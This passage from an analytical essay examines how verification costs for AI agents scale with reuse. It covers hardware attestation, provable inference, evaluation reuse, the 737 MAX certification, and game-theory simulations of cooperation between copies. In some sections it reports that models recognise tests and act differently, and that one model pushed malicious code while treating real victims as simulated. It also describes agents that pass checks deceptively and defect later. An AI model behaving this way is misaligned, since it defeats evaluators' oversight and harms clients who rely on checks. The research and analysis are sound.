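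That may satisfy a client who is about to deal with one copy. Across a million encounters, however, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 betrayals. It would take a million clean tests to bring the upper estimate down to three betrayals, and 3 million to bring it down to one. An insurer or regulator who wants to limit the total number of failures must therefore buy more testing as a codebase spreads. If every test costs the same, *C* then grows in step with *n*, and *C*/*n* stops falling. Only those who care about the risk per encounter keep the whole saving. (This comparison is an illustration using a standard statistical rule, not a result from the literature on simulation games.)

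The 3/*N* rule also requires the tests to resemble real use. A client who gives the agent a job in a language or market that the evaluators never tried can't rely on their result, even with a perfect copy.

### Proving which codebase an agent runs

Even if the full check was sound and covered the right range of inputs, the client still has to confirm that the agent it is dealing with is a copy of the one the evaluators examined.

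The simplest tool is a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same string under a modern hash function. If the evaluators publish the hash of the weights they examined, anyone who holds a file can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the two files are identical. It doesn't show that this file is the one in use, and a client who only receives replies has no file to hash. Hashes are also as brittle as CliqueBot, since changing one bit of the weights produces a new hash even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

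A *signed build* adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. The signature shows who approved the program and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the program is any good, or whether the developer built it from the source code that the evaluators read. For ordinary software, outsiders can check the second point by building the program again from the source and comparing hashes. Doing the same for a model's weights would mean repeating its training, which is far too expensive.

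*Hardware attestation* lets a client check which software is running. A protected part of the processor hashes the software as it loads. It then signs a report containing the hash and a random number that the client has just sent, so that the machine's owner can't reuse an old report. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the software also creates an encryption key inside the protected area and includes it in the report, the client knows that its messages reach only that program. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with such features.

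The client now has to trust the manufacturer, and to trust that the machine's owner, who has physical access, hasn't broken the protection. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the connection between current Intel server processors and their memory and extract attestation keys. Someone with such a key can sign a false report. Attestation also normally covers only the software as it loads, not the notes an agent has since added to its memory or tools that run on other machines.

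A client who is given a copy to inspect still needs these tools. Handing over complete code proves only that such a program exists, and a dishonest developer would hand over an honest program. The client can send the same inputs to the copy and the deployed agent and compare their replies. But the deployed agent could run the honest program as a component and pass every comparison by relaying its replies, then depart from them once, when there is enough money to steal.

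Proof that the honest program is running has a limit too, because the owner may be running a different program on another machine. This hardly matters if the checked program alone controls the client's savings, but it matters a great deal if the owner has made a promise about all of its agents, such as that none will copy the client's data.

### The cost of an identity check for a language model

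Most users of AI models have none of these assurances. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model or an attacker might tamper with the reply, and that users can't reliably detect either from the quality of the text. Similarly, evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

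FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, relies on cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated that reply, which the client can verify without seeing the weights. The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters.

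Pogorelec reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes. This is done once per model and covers roughly 16 million requests, or about 0.15 milliseconds per request. Proving runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor (a token is a word or part of a word), so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The client downloads a proof of nearly 19 megabytes and needs about 17 seconds to check it on 24 processor threads. The overhead per processor was about 72x relative to ordinary serving, and about 94x under the heaviest load.

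These costs follow the same form as the amortized cost *C*/*n* + *h*. Reuse makes the one-off step almost free, but each request still needs its own proof. Assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, proving one request costs less than a cent. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, an agent that handles a million tokens during a job would need about two and a half hours of proving, which would cost $7.60 in total and produce about 18 gigabytes of proofs. That cost is trivial compared with savings of $100,000, but it is a serious expense for a purchase where a check is worth at most $20.

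A client could save money by asking for proofs of only a few replies, chosen at random after the provider has sent them all. If the provider substituted another model for 5% of its replies, 60 random proofs would expose it with a probability of about 95%. A provider that cheats in a single reply out of 1,000 would escape 94% of the time. Sampling therefore works against habitual cost-cutting and poorly against one decisive betrayal. (These probabilities are calculated here.)

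The proof covers the model and its reply, but not what the surrounding software does with that reply. Somebody also has to check FlashProve's own code. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof assistant Lean, and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone still has to compare the formal statements by hand, but once that is done, every user can rely on the result.

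*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols for providers that already use a technique to keep prompts private. The protocols use the same technique to verify the computation. They need less computation than full cryptographic proofs but give weaker guarantees. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied proofs to the evaluation itself, so that a developer can show that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score. Combining such a proof with a proof for each reply would show a client that the reply came from the model that achieved the score, without anyone publishing the weights.

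### How updates use up the saving

An identity check fails as soon as the developer releases a new version, and it ought to, because nobody has examined the new version yet. If every release needs a new full check, a year's checks cost *C* times the number of releases. The table below uses the trust game's full check of $700,000, assumes free identity checks, and gives all amounts in thousands of dollars. (The calculation is an extension of the trust game and does not appear in the work of Kovařík and colleagues.)

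| Releases per year | *c* with 1,000 encounters a year | Client's payoff per encounter | *c* with 10,000 encounters a year | Client's payoff per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 0.07 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 21.5 | 0.28 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 0.84 | 24.0 |
| 52 | 36.4 | 0 (no trust) | 3.64 | 20.5 |
| 365 | 255.5 | 0 (no trust) | 25.55 | 0 (no trust) |

With 1,000 encounters a year, monthly releases raise the amortized cost from 0.7 to 8.4 and reduce the client's payoff by about 40%. Trust becomes impossible beyond 28 releases a year. A codebase with ten times as many encounters can have ten times as many releases before trust becomes impossible, so frequent updates hurt rare agents most.

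Customisation has the same effect. Suppose 50 customers share those 1,000 encounters equally, and each customer's standing instructions need a separate full check. Each check then serves only 20 encounters, fewer than the 35 needed for trust, even though all 50 customers use the same model.

In practice, developers and evaluators don't start again with every version. They carry over part of an earlier result, and developers can also release updates in stages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such attempt. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. One of the arguments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that experience with earlier Anthropic models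 makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

An argument of this kind takes much less work than a new investigation, but it relies on the new model resembling the old one in the ways that matter, and an update puts that resemblance in doubt. Sometimes no outside check happens. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without having sent it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

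### Agents that recognise a test

Even when the code is unchanged, a result can fail to carry over if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The test and the real encounter are then different inputs, and the evaluators have sampled only the test.

AISI's findings from December 2026 suggest that evaluators can no longer assume a model will mistake a test for real work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

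A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that come closer to measuring whether models act on it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A client who wants to reuse the audit needs to know this more than how often the effect occurred.

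The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the situation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being in a test. The improvement should carry over to real work if it came from training, but may not if it came from test awareness.

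Mistaking a real situation for a test can be just as dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. It is therefore safer to generalise from bad test results than from good ones. An agent that attacks people it believes are simulated may make the same error in deployment, whereas good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion.

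Suppose that in the trust game, an agent designed to cheat recognises the check, and passes it, with probability *q*. Against a client who always checks, cheating earns the developer 150*q* on average, which is more than the 25 from cooperating once *q* exceeds 1/6. Above that level, the client can't deter the developer even if checking is free, and has to walk away. (This calculation extends the 2023 model, which assumes that *q* is zero.) The AISI and Anthropic figures are not estimates of *q*, because they don't come from agents designed to cheat, but they make it hard to argue that *q* would be small for such an agent.

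### What an outside reviewer can add

Clients who can't run a full check themselves might rely on an independent review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one for METR in October, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

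Because the verdict rests on the model's limited abilities, it doesn't carry over to a more capable model, even if the developer changes nothing else. The August report dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and a second model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 before the review appeared and released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks afterwards.

The review was also less independent of the original check than a second investigation would have been. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A client who trusts the review is relying largely on evidence that Anthropic gathered. A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that nobody has settled methods for measuring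 whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

Clients reuse a wrong verdict as widely as a right one. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If 1,000 clients each check a flawed codebase separately, without sharing results, about 100 of them will wrongly trust it. If all 1,000 rely on one check, there is a 10% chance that all of them will wrongly trust it. The average number of misled clients is the same, but the shared check misleads either all of them or none.

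Sharing also makes it affordable to check more than once. Two independent checks would both miss the flaw only 1% of the time, and with 1,000 encounters they raise the amortized cost only from 0.7 to 1.4. The difficulty is independence. Two evaluators who use similar tests, or who both depend on the developer's report, are likely to miss the same things, and an agent that recognises one evaluator's test may well recognise the other's. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

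### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has long separated the full check from the identity check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines a new design once, through analysis, ground tests and flights that can take years, and then issues a *type certificate*. A manufacturer that wants to mass-produce the design must also show that its factory can reproduce it reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. To issue it, inspectors check that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in condition for safe operation, but they don't reassess the safety of the design itself.

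Earlier approval work can also carry over to an updated design. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, and the work then focuses on the changes and whatever they affect. The FAA issued the first 737's type certificate in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same certificate in March 2017.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the new model did not find out about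 the extension, so part of the check covered an earlier version of the software.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX repeatedly triggered the MCAS software, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor defect was specific to that aircraft, but the software's response was part of the approved design, so every MAX had it. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the design, if left unchanged, could lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people.

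Within days, regulators around the world had grounded all 387 aircraft. The flaw was in the approved design, so inspecting the aircraft one by one would not have helped. Only two aircraft of this design had crashed, more than four months apart, because a sensor had to fail to trigger the flaw. But once regulators no longer trusted the design, the others all stopped flying at about the same time, and in the United States they stayed grounded for 20 months.

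Every MAX had the same flaw, so the same repair could fix them all. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and stopped it from overpowering the pilots, and after the FAA approved the new version in November 2020, airlines could install it across the fleet. Regulators abroad had largely accepted the FAA's original approval, but this time several did their own reviews before letting the MAX return. The European Union's agency cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. These changes made both the full check and the identity check more expensive.

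## Whether cheaper checking makes common codebases more common

Because checks can be reused, a common codebase takes less work to trust than a rare one. This helps the common codebase spread only if whoever chooses between codebases benefits from the saving, and the saving outweighs differences in price, quality and suitability. Populations where reading code takes no effort are a useful baseline, because any concentration in them must have another cause.

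### Free reading leaves several winners

Duclaux and colleagues simulated such populations with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become a larger share of the population. They used a library of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a defector who met a cooperator scored 3 and the cooperator lost 1. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and all ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

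Most of these populations ended with more than one program. In 955 runs, three programs survived together: DupocBot; CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone; and TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. In eight runs, only DupocBot survived. Every pairing of the three programs cooperates, so each earns 2 whatever its share, and none has an advantage that would let it displace the others. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%, depending on the starting population.

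Full cooperation fell slightly, to 97.5% of populations, when Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs to the library, one of which defects only against DupocBot. It fell to 95.9% when they made the opposite assumption about an unsolved problem in logic that affects some pairings.

They also ran versions in which programs have only partial information about their opponents and cooperate if the opponent is sufficiently likely to be one they would cooperate with. In one set of runs, the required probability was 80%. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation. If information had a price, a small change in that price could therefore have a large effect on cooperation near the threshold and almost none elsewhere.

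### How a reading cost breaks the tie

CooperateBot never reads its opponent. If reading lowers a program's payoff at all, CooperateBot earns more than the other two survivors, in effect free-riding on their checks, and spreads at their expense. But once CooperateBots outnumber DupocBots by more than two to one, a program that always defects earns more than 3 × 2/3 = 2 and can invade.

Consider a population of only these three programs, and charge DupocBot a small amount *e* for each opponent it reads. The programs earn equal amounts only when defectors make up a share *e* of the population, DupocBots a third, and CooperateBots the rest. This balance is unstable. A small disturbance starts swings that grow until the defectors take over. A lone DupocBot then has nobody to cooperate with and still pays to read, so cooperation doesn't return. A lower reading cost slows this collapse without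 preventing it. (The calculation adds a reading cost to the payoffs of Duclaux and colleagues, who treat reading as free.)

In other models, cheap checking leads to better outcomes. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies users who deal repeatedly with AI developers. A developer can build a safe product at extra cost or build an unsafe one and risk a fine. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or pay to check it and respond to what they find. In one set of simulations, a safe product was worth 4 to the user, and the fine alone was too small to deter developers from building unsafe products.

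When checks cost little, developers quickly converged on safe products. The most common user strategy was to check every round and abandon a developer after three violations in a row. At a cost of 0.5 per check, users who never checked spread whenever developers behaved well. Developers then built unsafe products, users who checked became common again, and the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, users stopped adopting products, and most developers built unsafe ones.

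Bashir and colleagues charge the same price for checking every developer. Under the amortized-cost formula, with free identity checks, halving the number of encounters would double the price, which is enough to move a codebase from the cycles at 0.5 to the collapse at 1. Rare codebases would then lose their users first. (This step combines their results with the formula and isn't in their paper.)

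In both settings the check reduces the reader's payoff, so making that loss smaller benefits the reader first. A common codebase gains directly only if its own copies do the reading. Suppose A and B are equally good conditional cooperators. Each recognises its own copies without any loss, but loses *e* when it reads the other. If A has a share *p* of the population, it earns 2 − *e*(1 − *p*), while B earns 2 − *ep*. With *p* at 60% and *e* at 0.1, A earns 1.96 and B earns 1.94. A's lead grows with its share until B disappears, so a small early advantage in share can decide which codebase survives.

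This pressure is real but easy to offset. If B were 1% better at its work, it would earn another 0.02 and cancel A's lead. And if A's owners share one full check of B, *e* itself shrinks as encounters accumulate. (These figures are illustrative.)

### Language models that write their own programs

Concentration can also appear without a reading cost. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of one language model, Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where this helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how each type scored against every other type, then used replicator dynamics to work out which types would spread.

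The outcome depended on the game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The pure score-maximisers took over this game whatever the starting mix. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type were each stable once established, so the starting mix determined which one won.

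Since reading was free, differences in scores must explain these results. No codebase took over in the usual sense, because the agents kept rewriting their programs and all relied on the same underlying model. But the results suggest that different tasks favour different designs, which works against a single design winning across the whole economy.

The agents' programs also analysed the opponent's code most in the first of ten rounds, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier games. The effort of reading code may therefore matter less to agents that deal with each other for a long time than to agents that meet once.

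### Refusal, client choice and certification

The saving from shared checks could concentrate a market in three ways. Clients may refuse codebases that are too rare to be worth checking. They may also prefer common codebases because each encounter costs them less. Developers who pay for certification can spread the expense over more copies when a codebase is common.

The trust game shows how different these pressures are. The table below again assumes a full check of $700,000 and free identity checks, and gives payoffs per encounter in thousands of dollars. In the last column, the developer pays a trusted certifier for the full check, and clients rely on the certificate. (The certification column is an extension of the game studied by Kovařík and colleagues.)

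| Encounters sharing the check | Client's payoff if clients pay | Developer's payoff if clients pay | Developer's payoff if it pays for certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 (refused) | 0 (refused) | 1.7 |
| 100 | 16.25 | 25 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 24.1 | 25 | 24.3 |
| 10,000 | 24.9 | 25 | 24.9 |

Refusal works like a cliff. The developer's payoff jumps from 0 to 25 at 35 encounters and then stays there, so refusal eliminates very rare codebases but gives the largest no advantage over the merely viable. (An attacker may face a similar minimum, since an attack can also be too expensive to develop for a few copies.)

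The cliff does make it harder to enter the market. No client wants to pay for the first check of a new codebase unless enough others will share it, so each may wait for the others. A developer with $700,000 can solve this by paying for certification, which pays for itself after 28 encounters. A developer without that money may never get started, even with a better product.

Client choice keeps working above the threshold, but the advantage shrinks quickly. Developers feel this pressure only if they lose customers or have to lower their prices. To match an established codebase with 10,000 encounters, a newcomer with 1,000 would have to give up about $800 of its $25,000 per encounter, or 3%. A newcomer with only 100 encounters would have to give up about $9,300, more than a third. (These discounts come from solving the trust game again with a different division of the profit.)

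Certification shifts the same pressure to the developer. It costs the developer $700 per encounter at 1,000 encounters and $70 at 10,000. The larger developer can use the difference to undercut its rival or keep it as profit. But if clients trust the certificates, they no longer have a reason of their own to prefer the more common codebase. Certification replaces client choice as a source of concentration, so the two savings should not be added together.

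### How many codebases can a market support?

At 35 encounters per codebase, a client with 1,000 encounters who shares results with nobody can support at most 28 equally common codebases. Clients who pool their results and have a million encounters between them can support about 28,500. In general the limit is 20*N*/*C*, where *N* is the number of encounters across which results are shared and 20 is the highest price worth paying for a check, in thousands of dollars.

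| Cost of a full check | Viable codebases with 1,000 encounters | Viable codebases with 1 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | 28 | 28,571 |
| $7 million | 2 | 2,857 |
| $70 million | 0 | 285 |
| $700 million | 0 | 28 |
| $7 billion | 0 | 2 |

(These are calculations from the trust game, with free identity checks and equal shares for all codebases.)

Checking costs alone would limit clients to exactly one codebase only if the cost of a full check fell in a narrow range. With a million shared encounters, that range is $10 billion to $20 billion. Above $20 billion, clients could not trust any codebase. For the client with 1,000 encounters, the range is $10 million to $20 million.

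Smaller stakes sharply reduce the limit on the number of codebases. If the million encounters are purchases that earn the client $25 each, and a check is worth at most $20 per purchase, then with a $700,000 check the limit is 28 codebases instead of 28,571. Frequent updates also lower the limit. If every codebase needs twelve full checks over those million encounters, the limit in the original high-stakes example falls to 2,380.

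What clients pay for variety is a better measure of the pressure toward monoculture than whether a codebase is viable, because a barely viable codebase leaves the client with no gain. Each additional codebase adds 1.25*C*, or $875,000, to the total cost of distrust. Using ten codebases instead of one therefore costs $7.9 million more. Spread over a million encounters, this is about $8 each, or 0.03% of the client's $25,000. For the client with 1,000 encounters, it is $7,875 each, or 32%.

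A client who checks alone therefore has a strong reason to use very few codebases. But different clients could choose different ones, so the market might stay varied. Clients who pool their results have more reason to agree on common codebases, because they can use each other's checks, but less to gain from reducing the number, because sharing the work makes it practical to check many.

### When checks cover pairs or tasks

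The limit is much lower if an agent's behaviour depends on which agent it is dealing with, because the work grows quickly with the number of programs. The full set of twelve programs studied by Duclaux and colleagues has 78 possible pairings, including each program with itself. Their computer-checked proofs settle 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the open problem about proof lengths.

Suppose clients use agents too, both sides choose from the same *K* equally common codebases, and every combination of client's agent and developer's agent needs its own full check. Each of the *K*² combinations then has only *N*/*K*² encounters. For a $700,000 check, a million encounters support 169 codebases instead of 28,571, and 1,000 encounters support five instead of 28. An evaluator could avoid much of this work by establishing how an agent behaves toward any counterpart, or by checking one property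 across many codebases. (The square-root limit is another extension of the trust game.)

Differences between tasks can remove the advantage of uniformity. If each of ten jobs needs its own full check, evaluators have to run ten checks whether one general agent does all the jobs or ten specialised agents do one each. Uniformity reduces the checking needed only where a finding about an agent in one job also holds in another, as it might for the agent's honesty but probably not for its skill at tax law.

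### Hanson and Shulman on copies and specialisation

In an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues more generally that societies often turn down extra cooperation when it makes them less flexible. He compares family clans with AIs that show each other their source code and with groups of copied brain emulations that cooperate unusually well. Relatives who lived and worked together had strong reasons to cooperate, and farming societies benefited greatly. But industrial economies had to weaken the clans because they needed people to change jobs, move to new cities and deal fairly with strangers.

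Hanson expects organisations that employ emulations to be similarly wary of relying on one group of copies. The copies might favour each other, and an employer who preferred them would often hire a worker poorly suited to the job. Failures to cooperate in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma are also only a small fraction of what goes wrong in a modern economy. A commenter objected that cooperation and specialisation need not conflict, since a hand and an eye are specialised and still work together.

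The comparison with clans applies only partly to shared checks. Reusing a check requires copies to behave predictably, but not to be loyal to each other. A company can employ ten well-tested codebases without any of them forming a clan. Hanson's point about matching workers to jobs applies better. By the figures above, when a million encounters share their results, ten specialists only have to increase the client's profit by 0.03% on average to justify the extra checks.

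Shulman expected the freedom to copy and delete emulations to create the productivity advantage that would spread a single lineage. An emulation could save its state when rested and alert, and an employer could start a fresh copy from that state for each short job. Trainers could try different methods on thousands of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. Shulman noted that some improvements might work only for the emulation they were tested on, so a lineage with a head start would keep adding to its lead.

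In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson allowed for uniformity within a range of jobs but saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Species and human organisations often enforce shared values within small groups, but manage this much less in large ones. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described more cheaply.

Contracts can replace checks in the trust game as well. As an illustration, if courts recovered the stolen money in five out of six cases, a developer who defected would expect to keep 150 × 1/6 = 25, no more than it earns by cooperating. Clients could then trust a rare codebase as easily as a common one. Contracts work only if the client can identify the developer and the developer can pay, so checks should matter most for anonymous agents, foreign sellers and losses larger than the developer's assets.

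Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about how far the advantages of copying extend. For shared checks, this depends on how many jobs a single full check can cover. A check that covers a range of jobs favours using a common agent within that range, but gives users no reason to use the same agent outside it.

### Cheaper analysis and experience with a partner

Halving the cost of a full check doubles the number of codebases that a market can support, and saves a rare codebase more per encounter than a common one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent. The best model in their 2025 tests was right 88% of the time, and 84% after they scrambled the names in the code. These were short programs written by people, and analysing the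 weights of a large model is far harder.

AI has also made formal proofs cheaper. Duclaux and colleagues developed about 159,000 lines of code for a proof assistant in roughly two months, and AI agents wrote most of it. But cheaper analysis may not reduce the total cost of a check, because evaluators may use the saving to test more situations, and more capable agents may need more thorough testing.

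Experience with a partner can also reduce how much an agent spends on checks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly solve puzzles together and can pay to verify each other's work. The agents checked a partner less once it had a reliable record, and cited that record as their reason. Agents with the same prompt but no memory of earlier games checked far more often.

Experience with a developer can replace many checks. One type of user in the model by Bashir and colleagues checks every round until a developer has behaved well three times in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a reliable developer, this user makes an average of 4.75 checks instead of ten. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* includes a strategy designed to exploit such users by cooperating until they trust it and then defecting. Experience is therefore a better substitute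 for checks when many small deals precede any large one.

A client's own record with an agent helps agents with rare codebases as much as those with common ones. But if clients pool their records for all agents that share a codebase, a common codebase builds up a record faster. Shared records would therefore create pressure toward uniformity even if nobody ran a full check.

### Separating checks from other causes

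The training costs that Hammond and colleagues emphasise could easily outweigh the effect of checks. If training a model costs $1 billion and a full check costs $700,000, spreading both over a million encounters gives $1,000 of training and 70 cents of checking per encounter. Quality matters more than checks at this scale too. A model that increases the client's $25,000 profit by 1% is worth another $250 per encounter, while increasing the number of shared encounters from 100,000 to a million saves the client about $8. (The training cost is an assumption chosen for comparison.)

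Compatibility is another cause. Kovařík and colleagues describe a trust game with two ways to cooperate, in which both players lose heavily if they trust each other but choose different ways. A population playing this game would benefit from a common convention even if checks were free. It would not need a common codebase, though, since different programs can follow the same convention.

Training costs and checking costs predict different patterns of sharing. Training costs encourage developers to share a model, but customers can give that model different instructions and tools at little extra cost. If each customised version needs its own full check, checking costs encourage customers to share the instructions and tools too. Customers who accepted a supplier's standard setup even though it fit their needs less well would therefore be better evidence of pressure from checking costs than customers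 who merely chose the same model.

Researchers could also look at whether customers stay with a thoroughly checked old version when a better one is available at the same price. If they do, training costs don't explain their choice, but the effort of checking the new version or the ordinary effort of adapting to it might. To separate the two, researchers could offer some customers a completed check of the new version and compare how many switch with and without it.

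In a more direct experiment, researchers would pay for full checks of randomly chosen small codebases and publish the results. If checking costs keep customers away from small codebases, the checked ones should gain customers relative to similar ones without a paid check. To separate the effect of the saved expense from that of the good publicity, researchers could check both groups, publish the results for only one, and tell customers that the checkers chose at random which results to publish.

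Simulations could isolate the effect of reuse before anyone runs a market experiment. Neither Duclaux and colleagues nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner include a cost for reading, while Bashir and colleagues and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* use a cost that doesn't depend on how common a strategy is. Researchers could run the same population twice, once with a fixed reading cost and once with a cost that falls as a program becomes more common, keeping the average starting cost the same. Any additional concentration in the second run would come from reuse.

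## How identical agents behave toward one another

As a codebase spreads, its copies meet each other more often. If agents meet at random, two copies of the same codebase account for 9% of all meetings when that codebase runs 30% of agents, and 81% when it runs 90%. An agent that meets its copy may be able to skip the full check, because it can predict the copy's choice from its own. In other situations, copies interfere with each other even when their shared code has no defect.

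### Reasoning from a copy's choice

Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Oesterheld's table. The copies run the same code and face the same choice, so they will very probably do the same thing. Each can therefore expect a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so even a purely selfish agent should cooperate. This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome.

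*Causal decision theory* rejects the argument because it counts only what an action brings about. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, and whatever the other copy does, defecting earns a point more. A causal reasoner therefore defects, its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1. They have acted alike, as copies should, but they haven't cooperated. (CliqueBot escapes this objection, because its opponent reads its code and so a change to that code really does change what the opponent does.)

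If the evidential argument works, an agent needs only an identity check, and even an unreliable one may do. Suppose the other agent is a real copy with probability *b* and otherwise always defects. Cooperating then earns 3*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation pays once *b* exceeds a third. If a cooperator who meets a defector lost 10 instead of getting 0, *b* would have to exceed about 85%. (Both thresholds are illustrations.)

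The argument also requires both agents to face the same choice. In the trust game, the client decides whether to hand over money and the assistant decides whether to steal it, so "choosing alike" has no clear meaning, even if the client leaves its decision to a copy of the assistant. Similarity can replace a full check between agents in equal positions, such as two that share a resource, but it is little help to a customer who has to trust a supplier.

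Exact matches are also rare, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, but agents that are only similar may still be able to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and others, proves that agents that see only a single number measuring their similarity can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that read each other's code. The proof assumes that the agents are given this number and can trust it.

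### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models use a similarity score. They told each model to maximise its own points in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt said that the other agent had the same information and gave the similarity between the two agents' decision-making as a percentage. The researchers varied this score from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten responses for each setting.

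| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

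When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The percentages are rough because each setting had ten responses, but the difference between the six models in the first row and GPT 5.4 mini is too large to be due to chance.

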